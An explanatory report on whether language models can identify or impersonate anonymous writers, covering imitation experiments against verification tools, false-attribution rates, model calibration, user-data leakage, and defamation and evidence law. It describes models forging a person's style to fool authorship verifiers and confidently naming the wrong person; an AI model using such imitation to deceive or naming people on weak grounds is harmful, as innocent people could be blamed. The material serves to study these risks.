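Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's ideas, or what its author decided to say, from its prose, the words used to say it. If Dana lists her grievances and a chatbot writes them up, the ideas are hers and the prose is the chatbot's. If she asks a chatbot what people usually complain about in warehouses and rewrites the answer in her own words, the reverse is true. Models can often identify the source of each. On a sample of texts with human ideas and AI prose, Fable 5.2 judged the ideas human 99% of the time and the prose AI-written 81% of the time.

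Between those cases, the label depends on the definition. The researchers' test collections label any human text as AI prose if a language model has revised it, even if only a few words changed. The detector Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the amount of editing passes a threshold. If a chatbot corrected two spellings in Dana's complaint, the complaint would be AI prose by the first definition and probably human prose by the second.

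The table shows how much this affects attribution in the published peer reviews. It gives the share of reviewers each model identified, grouped by Pangram's label for the review.

| Pangram's label | Reviews | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 571 | 45.4% | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Mixed | 218 | 23.8% | 17.9% | 16.5% |
| AI | 770 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

The rewriting test suggests that AI rewriting disguises a writer less well than the bottom row might seem to show. Among the published reviews in that test that Pangram had not labelled AI, Opus 5.5 named 36% of the reviewers from the originals and about 25% after Argon had rewritten them. If a model had only reworded a person's criticisms in the AI-labelled reviews, Opus 5.5 should have named far more than 2% of the reviewers.

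The most likely explanation is that a model often supplied the criticisms as well, so the review contained little that could identify the reviewer. People who let AI write their reviews may also be less prominent researchers, whom a model would have trouble naming anyway. Comparing both kinds of review by the same people would help settle this, but few reviewers in the collection contributed more than one review.

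The question "did Dana write this?" can have two correct answers if Dana told a chatbot what to say and the chatbot wrote the sentences. If a forensic linguist compares the resulting complaint with Dana's emails, a method based on grammar should conclude that someone else wrote it. That would be true of the sentences, but it wouldn't show that someone else made the complaint. An employer looking for the person behind the complaint needs to know where the facts and opinions came from, and comparing style can't establish that once a machine has written the prose.

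### Imitating another person's messages

People also rewrite texts to make them look like someone else's. Zeng and Nini describe several murder cases in which the killer sent messages from the victim's phone or email account. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie during a round-the-world cruise and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists told their writing apart because Debbie used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

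A language model might pick up more of these habits than a person would. To find out, Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o imitate private individuals in emails, text messages and tweets. For each kind of writing, they took one text and asked GPT-4o to rewrite it in the style of each of the other people, with samples of the target's writing in the prompt. This kept the content the same for every target, but all the results come from only three source texts.

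The four prompting methods tested ranged from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which GPT-4o proposed three plans and voted on them, then wrote five drafts and voted again. None was consistently better than the others.

Six verification methods then compared the imitations with the targets' genuine writing. The likelihood ratios mostly favoured a different author, most strongly for tweets and least strongly for emails. The exception was AdHominem, whose results were close to neutral. This probably reflects AdHominem's weakness more than the quality of the imitations, since it also did poorly on ordinary texts in the tests by Nini and colleagues.

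The two other neural methods, LUAR and STAR, rejected the imitations more often than they rejected genuine texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher, in relative terms, for imitations than for genuine emails by other people. Because no rate can exceed 100%, LUAR must have correctly rejected at most 59% of those genuine emails.

Part of the explanation seems to be that people repeat themselves more than GPT-4o does. The imitations had a wider vocabulary and fewer repeated patterns than the targets' own messages, so a method that looks for a person's recurring phrases finds too few of them in the imitations. LUAR and STAR may also have detected a general difference between human and AI prose rather than anything specific to the target.

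If so, the methods would protect Dana from a forged email. But if she wrote a message herself and asked a chatbot to polish it, they might wrongly reject her as the author, which could mislead a court.

### An easier verifier to fool

Alperin and colleagues reached a much more alarming conclusion about imitation. They gave Mistral 7B four to eight stories by each of the five most prolific authors in their fan-fiction collection, and had it rewrite other people's stories in each author's style. They counted an attempt as successful if BigBird correctly classified the two authors as different people before the rewrite but classified them as the same person afterward.

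The 78% success rate they emphasize was for a single author. With all the sample stories, Mistral's rate ranged from 35% to 75% across the five authors and averaged about 50%. A larger model from the same company averaged 55%. Four of the five imitations worked better with three stories than with all of them.

Some imitations changed more than the style. One original passage says that a character sighed with relief and that some papers weren't important. Mistral's version begins with someone exclaiming "Whew!" and retells the scene in the first person. Such changes might suit a fan-fiction author who writes that way, but a forger would have little use for a complaint that changed who did what.

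The test also doesn't show whether Mistral captured each author's individual style. BigBird could misattribute a rewrite just because it looks more like fan fiction in general. The researchers could check this by having Mistral imitate one author and then testing whether BigBird attributes the result to another. If it did so as often as it attributed the result to the imitated author, the imitation would not be specific to that author.

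### Imitating someone from memory

GPT-4o and Mistral imitated each target using samples of the target's writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and asked it for two comments in that user's style. They then gave each comment back to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written it. The table shows how often Opus 5.5 named the target for at least one of the two comments.

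| Accounts | Number | Opus 5.5 named the target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Familiar, but not identified from real comments | 219 | 4% |
| Unfamiliar, but identified from real comments | 31 | 16% |
| Unfamiliar, and not identified from real comments | 149 | 0% |

Across all 565 accounts, there were 88 successes (16%). Opus 5.5 rated the users in both of the first two rows as familiar, but by its own judgement it could imitate people convincingly mostly when it could also recognize their real writing. Imitation and recognition seem to rely on the same stored associations.

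That also makes the test circular. If Opus 5.5 associates a username with complaints about a certain programming language, it can write such a complaint and then attribute it to the same username. Another model, or a regular on the forum, might not link the complaint to that username. In a stronger test, Opus 5.5 would write the comments, and a different company's model would attribute a mix of these and genuine comments by the same users.

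### Why the results disagree

| Test | Imitator | What the imitator had | Attributor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Nini | GPT-4o | Samples of the target's messages, and another person's text to rewrite | Six verification methods | Mostly rejected |
| Alperin and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Four to eight stories by the target, and another person's story to rewrite | One verification method | Accepted about half the time |
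| Desai and colleagues | Opus 5.5 | A username and a forum | Opus 5.5 | Target named for 16% of accounts |

BigBird was probably easier to fool than the six methods, so the results don't suggest that Mistral is a better mimic than GPT-4o, a much more capable model. BigBird's operators had set its cut-off so that it made the two kinds of error equally often on ordinary human texts, which didn't prepare it for machine-written ones. The six methods weren't specially prepared for machine-written text either, but most happened to be good at rejecting GPT-4o's prose.

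The targets differed too. Prolific fan-fiction authors share characters, settings and storytelling conventions with many other writers, which may make their stories easier to confuse with one another than private emails are. Opus 5.5 also had an advantage because it already had information about some of the people it imitated.

Freedom to choose the content may matter most. GPT-4o and Mistral had to keep the content of someone else's text, so they could change little except style. Opus 5.5 could also choose the subject and opinions, and its attributor could use them as evidence. The 45% figure therefore doesn't show that Opus 5.5 can copy anyone's punctuation or grammar.

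If Marcus wanted to forge a complaint by Dana, his situation would be closest to the one Zeng and Nini tested, because Dana is a private person and he has her messages. With GPT-4o and an ordinary prompt, he would probably fail to fool a forensic linguist. He might do better if he used a newer model, trained one on her emails, or revised the forgery until a verification program accepted it. None of these experiments tested those methods of imitating private people.

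But Marcus may only need to fool a manager, and none of the three tests used human readers. Zeng and Nini cite other research in which people often failed to notice a language model's imitations. Marcus might not have to copy Dana's style at all, because a complaint that mentions nine years on trawlers would point to her however it was written.

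## Wrong names, and how far a model's confidence can be trusted

Attribution software can mistakenly name Dana as the author of a complaint she didn't write, whereas Marcus would have to work to get her blamed for it. How much weight a name deserves depends on how often the software is wrong and how many people it could have named.

### One author among a thousand employees

Suppose the company can't tell which shift the complaint came from, so it tests all 1,000 employees, one of whom is the author. Its software flags 99% of true authors and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These invented rates are generous, since LambdaG wrongly matched 4.5% of strangers even on chat logs.

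| | Expected number flagged | Expected number not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| The author (1 person) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Everyone else (999 people) | 9.99 | 989.01 |

The software flags about 11 people, and about ten of them did not write the text. If Dana is among the 11 and nothing else sets her apart, the probability that she is the author is 0.99 / (0.99 + 9.99), or 9%.

A flagged employee such as Dana has a 91% chance of being innocent, even though the software flags only 1% of innocent employees. A manager who confuses the two figures may conclude that Dana is 99% likely to be guilty.

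The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A flag is 99 times as likely for the author as for anyone else (0.99 / 0.01), and the initial odds that Dana is the author are 1 to 999. Multiplying the odds by 99 gives 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. For Dana to be 95% likely to be the author, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 19,000.

If the company first established that the author works nights, the same flag would raise the probability that Dana wrote the complaint from 10% to 92%. Checking the rota would therefore help more than any plausible improvement in the software. A flag is weaker evidence if the author may not be on the list. If there is an even chance that a former employee wrote the complaint, a flagged person among the 1,000 current employees has less than a 5% chance of being the author.

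A second program would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Two flags would then give a ratio of 9,801 and a probability of 91%. But both programs use the same 150 words, so both could easily flag the wrong person if a colleague happens to write like the author.

The 1% is also an average, and the risk can vary widely between people. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian, 2025) tested five embedding systems on bloggers, fan-fiction writers and Reddit users. Each system ranked every candidate by similarity to a query author's writing. The researchers then counted how often each person appeared in the top ten for texts by someone else, and compared this with a random ranking.

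With one system, a Reddit user appeared in the top ten 39 times as often as expected. LUAR, the most accurate system, put 821 of 9,000 bloggers in the top ten more than twice as often as expected. A few people would exceed that rate by chance, and anyone who writes like the author should rank higher than a random stranger. But the people at highest risk were those whose writing was close to the collection's average, presumably because an average style is fairly similar to everyone's. Dana could therefore come under suspicion because her writing is ordinary.

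### A wrong name or no name

A language model that works from memory gives one name or none, so its mistakes depend partly on how willing it is to give none. Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, cut ten popular old books into 400-word passages and asked three open models who wrote each one. They checked up to 162 answers per book by hand. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

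| Model | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Share of names that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1,101 | 404 | 20 | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | 638 | 427 | 460 | 60% |
| Gemma 7B | 468 | 483 | 574 | 49% |

Mixtral was right about every passage by Jane Austen and Charles Dickens. Of its 404 wrong names, 381 were for passages by the 18th-century novelist Tobias Smollett. It named him correctly only 87 times in 486. An overall error rate can hide that a model is usually wrong about a particular writer. Smollett's three novels had more downloads from the free library Project Gutenberg than Dickens's *Great Expectations*, so nobody could have predicted this result from the books' popularity there.

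The researchers also proposed a Simple Hallucination Index:

index = o / (o + u) × (1 − c/t)

Here c is the number of right names, o the number of wrong names, u the number of passages with no name, and t the total number of passages. Since o + u equals t − c, the formula reduces to o/t, the share of passages that got a wrong name. For Mixtral, the index had a correlation of −0.9996 with accuracy. That is weak evidence for the index, because Mixtral almost never declined to name an author, so nearly all its answers that weren't right were wrong names.

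These models are old, and the books were probably in their training data, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But with current models there is still a tradeoff between giving wrong names and giving no name. Desai and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 on 500 Reddit comments and 500 published peer reviews, using two prompts. Their usual prompt told the model to give its best answer even when unsure, while the other only asked who wrote the text.

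| Texts | Prompt | Named someone | Right | Share of names that were right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit comments | Best answer | 480 | 181 | 38% |
| Reddit comments | Plain question | 296 | 157 | 53% |
| Published reviews | Best answer | 442 | 134 | 30% |
| Published reviews | Plain question | 294 | 128 | 44% |

A manager who won't accept "I don't know" as an answer will mostly get more wrong names. Pressing the model for an answer produced 24 more right names and 160 more wrong ones on Reddit, and six more right names and 142 more wrong ones on the reviews. Both samples had more than the usual share of writers the model knew, so the percentages are higher than they would be for the full collections.

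The model sometimes gave the risk of naming the wrong person as its reason for declining. When the researchers asked the plain question through Claude Code, the model gave a name for only 34 of the 500 Reddit users, and 22 of those names were correct. It refused 443 times and mentioned the harm of a wrong name in 422 of those refusals.

### What a stated confidence is worth

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 30% of the answers it gives with 30% confidence should be correct. (Forensic linguists use "calibration" slightly differently, to mean converting scores into likelihood ratios.) Desai and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on about 3,100 recent public texts, which were stories, papers, Reddit comments and published peer reviews. This comparison did not include the confidential ICML reviews.

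| Model | Average stated confidence | Right | Wrong with confidence of 80% or more, as a share of all answers | Answers with confidence of 25% or more | Right among those |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | 0.3% | 25.0% | 86.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 0.4% | 18.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 1.3% | 16.0% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 3.3% | 26.7% | 52.6% |
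| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 72.0% | 7.4% |

The same stated confidence can mean very different things from different models. Fable 5.2 named Caspar Kaiser as a reviewer with only 27% confidence, but it tends to be underconfident in this range, as 87% of its answers at 25% or above were right. Below 25%, only about 7% were right. DeepSeek was overconfident, giving at least 25% confidence for most texts even though it was nearly always wrong.

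Confidence can still be useful when a model is badly calibrated. Argon was right about half the time when its confidence was 25% or above, and about 1% of the time when it was lower. Someone who had tested Argon on texts by known authors could learn to ignore its less confident answers.

The 0.3% figure for Fable 5.2 means that about nine of some 3,100 answers were both very confident and wrong. Most answers weren't very confident, so the chance that a very confident answer is wrong must be higher than 0.3%. If the model had stated 80% or more confidence for one text in twenty, for example, about 6% of those answers would have been wrong.

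Desai and colleagues conclude that someone can rely on the strongest model's confident answers and "be right almost every time". That may be true of its most confident answers, but at the 25% threshold more than one in eight of the names it gave were wrong.

### Why the figures may not hold elsewhere

The 87% also depends on whose texts the researchers collected. For every 1,000 texts, Fable 5.2 confidently named the right writer about 217 times and the wrong one 34 times. With posts on a company's internal forum, it might be able to identify only a tenth as many of the writers. If it still made confident mistakes just as often, it would give about 22 right names and 34 wrong ones, so only 39% of its confident names would be right.

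The base-rate problem applies here too. The assumption that confident mistakes would stay equally common is a guess, since the model might lower its confidence when it doesn't recognize the writing. Most texts in the collection were by people Fable 5.2 couldn't name, so the 87% came from a fairly demanding test. But those people were still mostly academics, authors and Reddit users who write long comments.

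If a model has never learned about Dana, it can't produce her name from memory, so any name it gives for her complaint will be wrong, even if it states 60% confidence in that name.

The calibration figures come from original texts, so they may not hold for rewritten ones. A paraphrased peer review, for example, may keep the specialist objections that point to a small field but lose the phrasing that distinguished its author from others in that field. A well-calibrated model would then become less confident, while a poorly calibrated one would name the field's best-known member as confidently as before. Deliberate imitation is an even harder case, because the forger wants the model to be confident in the wrong name.

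### Asking five times

Someone who doubts a model's answer can ask again, but the answer often changes. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 1,240 Reddit comments five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 404 of them (32.6%), although its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%.

| Answers over five runs | Comments |
|---|---:|
| Same answer every time, and right | 310 |
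| Same answer every time, and wrong | 94 |
| Answers varied, and some were right | 146 |
| Answers varied, and none were right | 690 |

When a model's answers varied from run to run, the correct name usually wasn't among them, so variation is a good reason for distrust. Consistent answers are much more likely to be right, but 23% of them were still wrong.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals random variation, but it can't reveal a bias that affects every run, because the model uses the same weights and reads the same text each time. Taking the most common answer doesn't remove such a bias. In Järviniemi's 30 runs on his own short messages, the most common answer was Kaj Sotala.

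Fable 5.2 also identified users more consistently when it rated them as more familiar. It was right in all five runs for 93% of comments by the users it rated most familiar, but for only one of 281 comments by users it rated completely unfamiliar. Repeated runs therefore help least with people the model doesn't know, such as Dana.

Asking a different company's model is a somewhat better check. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave three different names for Piper's unpublished column, so anyone who saw all three answers would have had reason to doubt them. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies train them on much of the same web text and they can name many of the same people. Someone who already suspects Dana can also keep asking or switching models until one names her.

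### Famous writers and close friends

In a post quoted in SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026), Piper said that models had generally given "flattering wrong answers" when she showed them 1,000 words of her unpublished writing. For her school progress report, ChatGPT guessed Freddie deBoer, who often writes about education, and Gemini guessed the essayist Duncan Sabien. For her film review, Gemini guessed the novelist Ursula Vernon, and Claude Opus 4.6 insisted on the critic Elizabeth Sandifer.

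Models can also name a writer's friends instead of the writer. Piper got permission to test messages that a close friend had posted in a channel on Discord, a chat service. The friend had no public social media accounts and had published little online. Opus 4.7 failed to name her, but it guessed Piper and another person with an internet presence, both close friends of hers who were in the same channel. Given other passages, it named other mutual friends. When Piper tried a different friend's writing, the model named yet another friend.

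Piper thinks that people pick up habits of style from their subculture, while Mills sees the result as support for his theory about famous writers. Both could be right. Shared subjects probably matter too, since friends in one channel talk about the same things. A bias towards Piper can't fully explain the result, because the model also named friends other than her. But she tried only a handful of messages, so nobody knows how often this happens.

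Järviniemi saw a similar cluster across many of his experiments, where most of Opus 4.7's guesses were Sotala, Rauno Arike or Järviniemi himself. All three are from Finland or Estonia and write on the forum LessWrong. In 14 of 30 runs, the model also named Oliver Habryka in its reasoning and immediately ruled him out for not being Finnish. Järviniemi, whose first name is Olli, suspects that the model partly recognized him but couldn't produce his first name.

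These mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because they look plausible. The manager would dismiss a model's claim that a French novelist wrote the warehouse complaint, but might believe the model if it named a colleague who has tea with Dana every night and complains about the same door in the same words. A wrong name can also lead to the right person, since an investigator who learns the names of two of the author's friends has far fewer people left to consider.

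### Whose quotations models credit

A related error is failing to credit the real author. In their test on published quotations, Berman and colleagues compared groups of equally famous people, judging fame by Google results.

GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were still about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for White women, Black men or Black women. Across the models, accuracy was lowest for Black women. In a second collection covering four racial groups, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Asian or Latino authors.

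The researchers also asked models to summarize the context in which each quotation was written, without asking for the author. GPT-5.1 gave no name for 47% of quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. The gap averaged 15 percentage points across all the models. A model can omit the name even when it has it. When the prompt gave the author along with the quotation, Llama-4 Maverick still failed to credit 15% of White men's quotations and 26% of Black women's.

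Google results are a rough measure of fame. Of two people with equally many results, one may appear in a model's training data mostly beside her own words and the other mostly in news reports about him. The gaps therefore don't prove that models treat authors they have memorized equally well differently, at least when the prompt doesn't supply the name. But whatever the cause, people lose credit for their words when a model attributes them to someone else.

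The same gap could protect an anonymous writer, because a model that rarely credits someone's published work may also be worse at identifying their unsigned work. To find out who is harmed by wrong attributions, researchers would have to record whose names the models give by mistake. If the names are mostly those of well-known White men, those men would get most of the undeserved credit and blame.

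### Information about the person asking

A model may also get a name from the user's account rather than from the text. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes how Claude Code shows the model the email address of anyone logged in with an Anthropic account. Memory files, folder names and settings can also reveal who the user is.

Zhong and colleagues studied how information about the user affects tasks unrelated to the user's identity, such as grading answers or estimating the model's own chance of solving a problem. Telling Claude that the user was a well-known AI researcher changed its answers slightly. Its confidence in solving hard problems, for example, shifted by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The model's visible reasoning mentioned the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials. The study didn't test authorship, but the result suggests that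 an email address could influence an attribution without appearing in the model's explanation.

A leak of this kind can make a model seem better at recognizing writers than it is, because people often test it on their own work. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, tried to prevent this when he repeated Piper's experiment. He cleared his custom instructions, changed his display name to "Unknown Visitor" and used a private chat. He says that in a separate chat with the same settings, Claude claims to know nothing about the user. Claude still reliably identified him from his writing, although he calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities. This is one person's report, but the precautions are worth copying.

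When someone other than the user wrote the text, the leak can lead the model to name an innocent person. If Marcus pasted Dana's complaint into Claude Code from his own account, the model would see his email address next to it and might name him. One of Piper's readers kept getting names from a list of writers in his preferences. A manager's saved notes could do more harm. If they describe Dana as a troublemaker, hers may be the only employee's name the model has, and it might name her even if someone else wrote the complaint.

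## Who answers for an attribution

Several people are usually involved when a wrong attribution damages someone's reputation or leads to the loss of a job. A developer trained the model, a user asked it who wrote the text, and an editor or manager chose to believe the answer. Courts have more experience with attributions by human experts than with those by language models, including one that followed the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

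### The anthrax letters

Letters containing anthrax killed five people in autumn 2001. Two years later, *Vanity Fair* published "The Message in the Anthrax" by Don Foster, an English professor who specialized in what he called literary forensics and had correctly named Joe Klein as the author of *Primary Colors*. Foster wrote that the FBI should concentrate its search on Steven Hatfill, a doctor and former army scientist. *Reader's Digest* printed a shorter version. The authorities never charged Hatfill, who sued Foster and both publishers for libel.

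In *Hatfill v. Foster* (2005), Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the libel claims. She ruled that readers could reasonably take the article to mean that Hatfill was the murderer, and that calling it opinion was no defence. She quoted a Supreme Court decision saying that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as calling him a liar outright. Giving reasons doesn't necessarily help, because the reasons may be wrong or incomplete, or the speaker may have misjudged them. So a manager who circulates a printout saying that Dana "probably" committed some offence, and giving five reasons, might get little protection from that word.

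McMahon had to assume at that stage that Hatfill's allegations were true, so she didn't decide whether the article was false. *Reader's Digest* editors had cut much of what Hatfill objected to most, but McMahon let the claim against them proceed too, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Defamation lawsuit over anthrax story can continue* (2005). The case never reached trial. Foster and *Vanity Fair*'s owner settled and retracted any implication that Hatfill was guilty, the committee reported in *Hatfill settles with Vanity Fair* (2007).

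Hatfill also sued the *New York Times* over five columns about the investigation, but an appeal court upheld judgment for the newspaper (Holland & Knight, *Fourth Circuit Throws Out Hatfill Libel Claim Against The New York Times*, 2008). He sued federal officials too, for leaking information about him, and in 2008 they agreed to pay him $5.8 million. According to Prison Legal News' *Army Scientist Paid $5.8 Million to Settle Anthrax Accusations Defamation Suit*, the judge in that case had found "not a scintilla of evidence" linking him to the attacks.

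Foster signed his article, so Hatfill knew whom to sue. Responsibility is harder to assign when the name comes from a chatbot.

### What a developer can prevent

A developer can't check whether its model has named the right person, because the developer doesn't know who wrote the text. But it can measure how often the model is wrong and train the model to decline to name an author.

Models rarely refuse to name an author when people use them through an API, the paid connection that programmers use. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but still for fewer than 2% of documents. That includes the 24 Fable 5.2 responses that Anthropic's systems blocked, 20 of them about published peer reviews. Fable 5.2 also answered "anonymous" 151 times, mostly because it found too little evidence. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals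 and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person.

In Claude Code, the same model gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. Desai and colleagues cite this as evidence that developers could make refusals more common. They told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

More refusals would probably stop some casual snooping. But Claude Code still answered for about three-quarters of the comments, and a determined user can switch to the API. A blanket refusal would also turn away scholars working on old plays and people who want to know whether their own anonymous writing is safe. And refusal policies can't stop someone who downloads a model and retrains it. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only downloadable model that Desai and colleagues asked to name human authors, was bad at it.

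Developers also decide what their models learn from. Deleting ten years of Reddit comments doesn't remove them from models already trained on them, and only the developer can leave them out of the next model.

### When a chatbot makes a false statement about someone

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. The summary included a false claim that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in what was apparently the first defamation case over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

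A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists three independent grounds:

1. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact. The ABA Journal reported that the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong.
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, either through ordinary negligence or under the stricter "actual malice" standard that applies to public figures.
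3. He had not shown any damage. He admitted as much under questioning, and he couldn't seek punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains.

Dana might have a better case on the first and third grounds. If her manager believed the chatbot and fired her, she could point to a reader who took the answer as fact and to the wages she lost. She would probably still struggle with the second. As a private person she wouldn't have to prove actual malice, but she would have to show that the developer had been careless. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* notes that the court rejected the idea that a developer is automatically liable when its model makes something up.

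The details of the answer would matter too. If the model gave Dana's name with 27% confidence, the developer could argue that the model had offered a guess. That argument would be weaker for a company that sold its software to employers as a way of identifying authors. The ruling came from a state trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

A false attribution may also not be defamatory. Saying that someone mailed anthrax damages their reputation, but saying that Dana complained about a broken door might not, even if it gets her dismissed.

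The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase mistakes, whether or not they damage anyone's reputation. The Austrian campaign group noyb has cited this duty in complaints against OpenAI. A 2024 complaint concerned a public figure's date of birth, and a 2025 complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons.

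"Dana wrote this" is also a claim about an identifiable person, so the duty of accuracy seems to apply. It could be hard to enforce against a developer, because there may be no stored record to correct. The model produces her name only when someone shows it the complaint. An employer that records the attribution in her personnel file does create a record, and has its own duty to keep it accurate.

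### How a score becomes a public charge

Two disputes in autumn 2026 began when people posted scores from Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Both show how few steps separate a program's output from a public accusation, although neither was about naming an unknown author.

On 21 September, an anonymous X account with 92 followers claimed that AI had written almost all of *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Haitian-born Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien. The book was on the shortlist for the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize. The account's evidence was a set of Pangram screenshots. *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (de Vignemont, 2026) recounts that newspapers tried other detectors and got conflicting results, but that the Goncourt Academy removed the book from its shortlist within days. Orélien says he wrote the book himself.

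Pangram estimates that its detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000. If that rate applied to French novels, a false alarm about any one book would be very unlikely. Desai and colleagues found no false alarms among 9,687 human texts, which is consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 3,200. But the texts were all in English, and one of the researchers works for Pangram. Neither figure shows how reliable the detector is on a French novel.

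The newspaper *Le Figaro* later revealed that one of its columnists, Samuel Fitoussi, was behind the account. He said he had worked with four other people. De Vignemont argues that the accusers wanted to embarrass a literary establishment they consider "woke" and to bring down an immigrant author. Their motives can't show whether the score was right, but may have affected which book was tested and publicized. The Academy then ran the other 15 shortlisted books through Pangram. Its president said they had passed, apart from "a few ridiculous dregs", and didn't name the books concerned.

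The second dispute concerned an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, which the *New York Times* published on 25 November. Readers posted Pangram results suggesting that AI had written over 70% of it. Kelsey Piper, whose unpublished writing Claude had recognized, was among those who publicly called the essay AI-written. Alpert denied using AI and said the essay had gone through several rounds of revision with the paper's editors.

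Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, ran the essay through Pangram again and got the same result. This confirmed that the screenshots were genuine, but it wasn't independent evidence of AI use, because the same program produced both scores. Her other check was more useful because it showed that Pangram doesn't simply mistake Alpert's older style for AI. Pangram classified articles he wrote in the 2010s, before chatbots, as entirely human, but several from 2026 as over 90% AI-generated. Alpert says that his style has changed and that many editors have shaped it, and the comparison can't rule out that this explains the higher scores.

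Alpert complained that such accusations are easy to make and hard to defend against, and asked whether writers must now document their work in case they have to prove it is theirs. A writer accused of using AI can at least show dated drafts and notes. Dana didn't write the complaint, so had no drafts or notes to offer as evidence.

An accusation doesn't always end in punishment. In May 2026, people accused a writer competing for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the writer's story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for being naive. The writer was cleared of misconduct, and the story later won the overall prize.

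Traditional stylometry can also fail to give editors a clear answer. In 2026 the *New York Times* journalist John Carreyrou argued that the computer scientist Adam Back had created Bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, which Back denies. According to Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*, computerized stylometry gave Carreyrou unsatisfactory results, so he compared vocabulary, hyphenation mistakes and British spellings himself. That may have been reasonable, since software can miss odd habits. But the more methods someone tries, the more likely one is to produce a match by chance, so readers need to know about the tests that failed.

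### What a court would ask

Under Rule 702, the side offering an expert in a US federal court must show that the testimony will probably help the court, that it rests on sufficient facts, and that the expert has reliably applied a reliable method. An expert who relies on a chatbot has to justify the chatbot in the same way. *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, a CBS News report from September 2026, describes an expert witness who had used ChatGPT to help create his report.

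The rules are less clear when no expert is involved. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no US rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to the abstract quoted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). By the same reasoning, Dana's manager could perhaps testify that a chatbot had named her as the author.

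A committee of judges and lawyers proposed closing this gap with a new Rule 707, which would apply the tests in Rule 702 to a machine's output even if no expert presented it. After mixed public comments, the committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new draft covers only AI, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes a draft note on what judges should consider, which the table applies to a chatbot that has picked Dana from a list of night-shift workers.

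| What a judge would consider | The chatbot's answer about Dana |
|---|---|
| Does the training data represent the people in the case? | The developer keeps the data secret, and Dana has published very little. |
| Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances? | Not on short complaints by private employees. |
| Can others reproduce the output? | Often not. Fable 5.2 gave the same name in all five runs for only a third of Reddit comments. |
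| Have independent evaluators tested the system? | Partly. Researchers have tested its answers, but can't inspect its weights or training data. |
| Does the other side know how the system works? | The model gives reasons, but they may not be why it chose her. |
| Do studies show a low error rate? | Not for people like her. |

The chatbot's answer would probably fail. An answer about a machine-learning peer review would do better, because researchers have tested Fable 5.2 on thousands of such reviews. Under the draft note, a court should usually reject a process that nobody can explain, but good validation studies, presented by an expert, could make up for the lack of an explanation.

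A forensic linguist using LambdaG would have less trouble with disclosure, since the method's steps are published and it can highlight the passages that affected the result. But in the test on short reviews, it wrongly matched a quarter of the pairs written by different people. A court might admit such evidence but give it very little weight.

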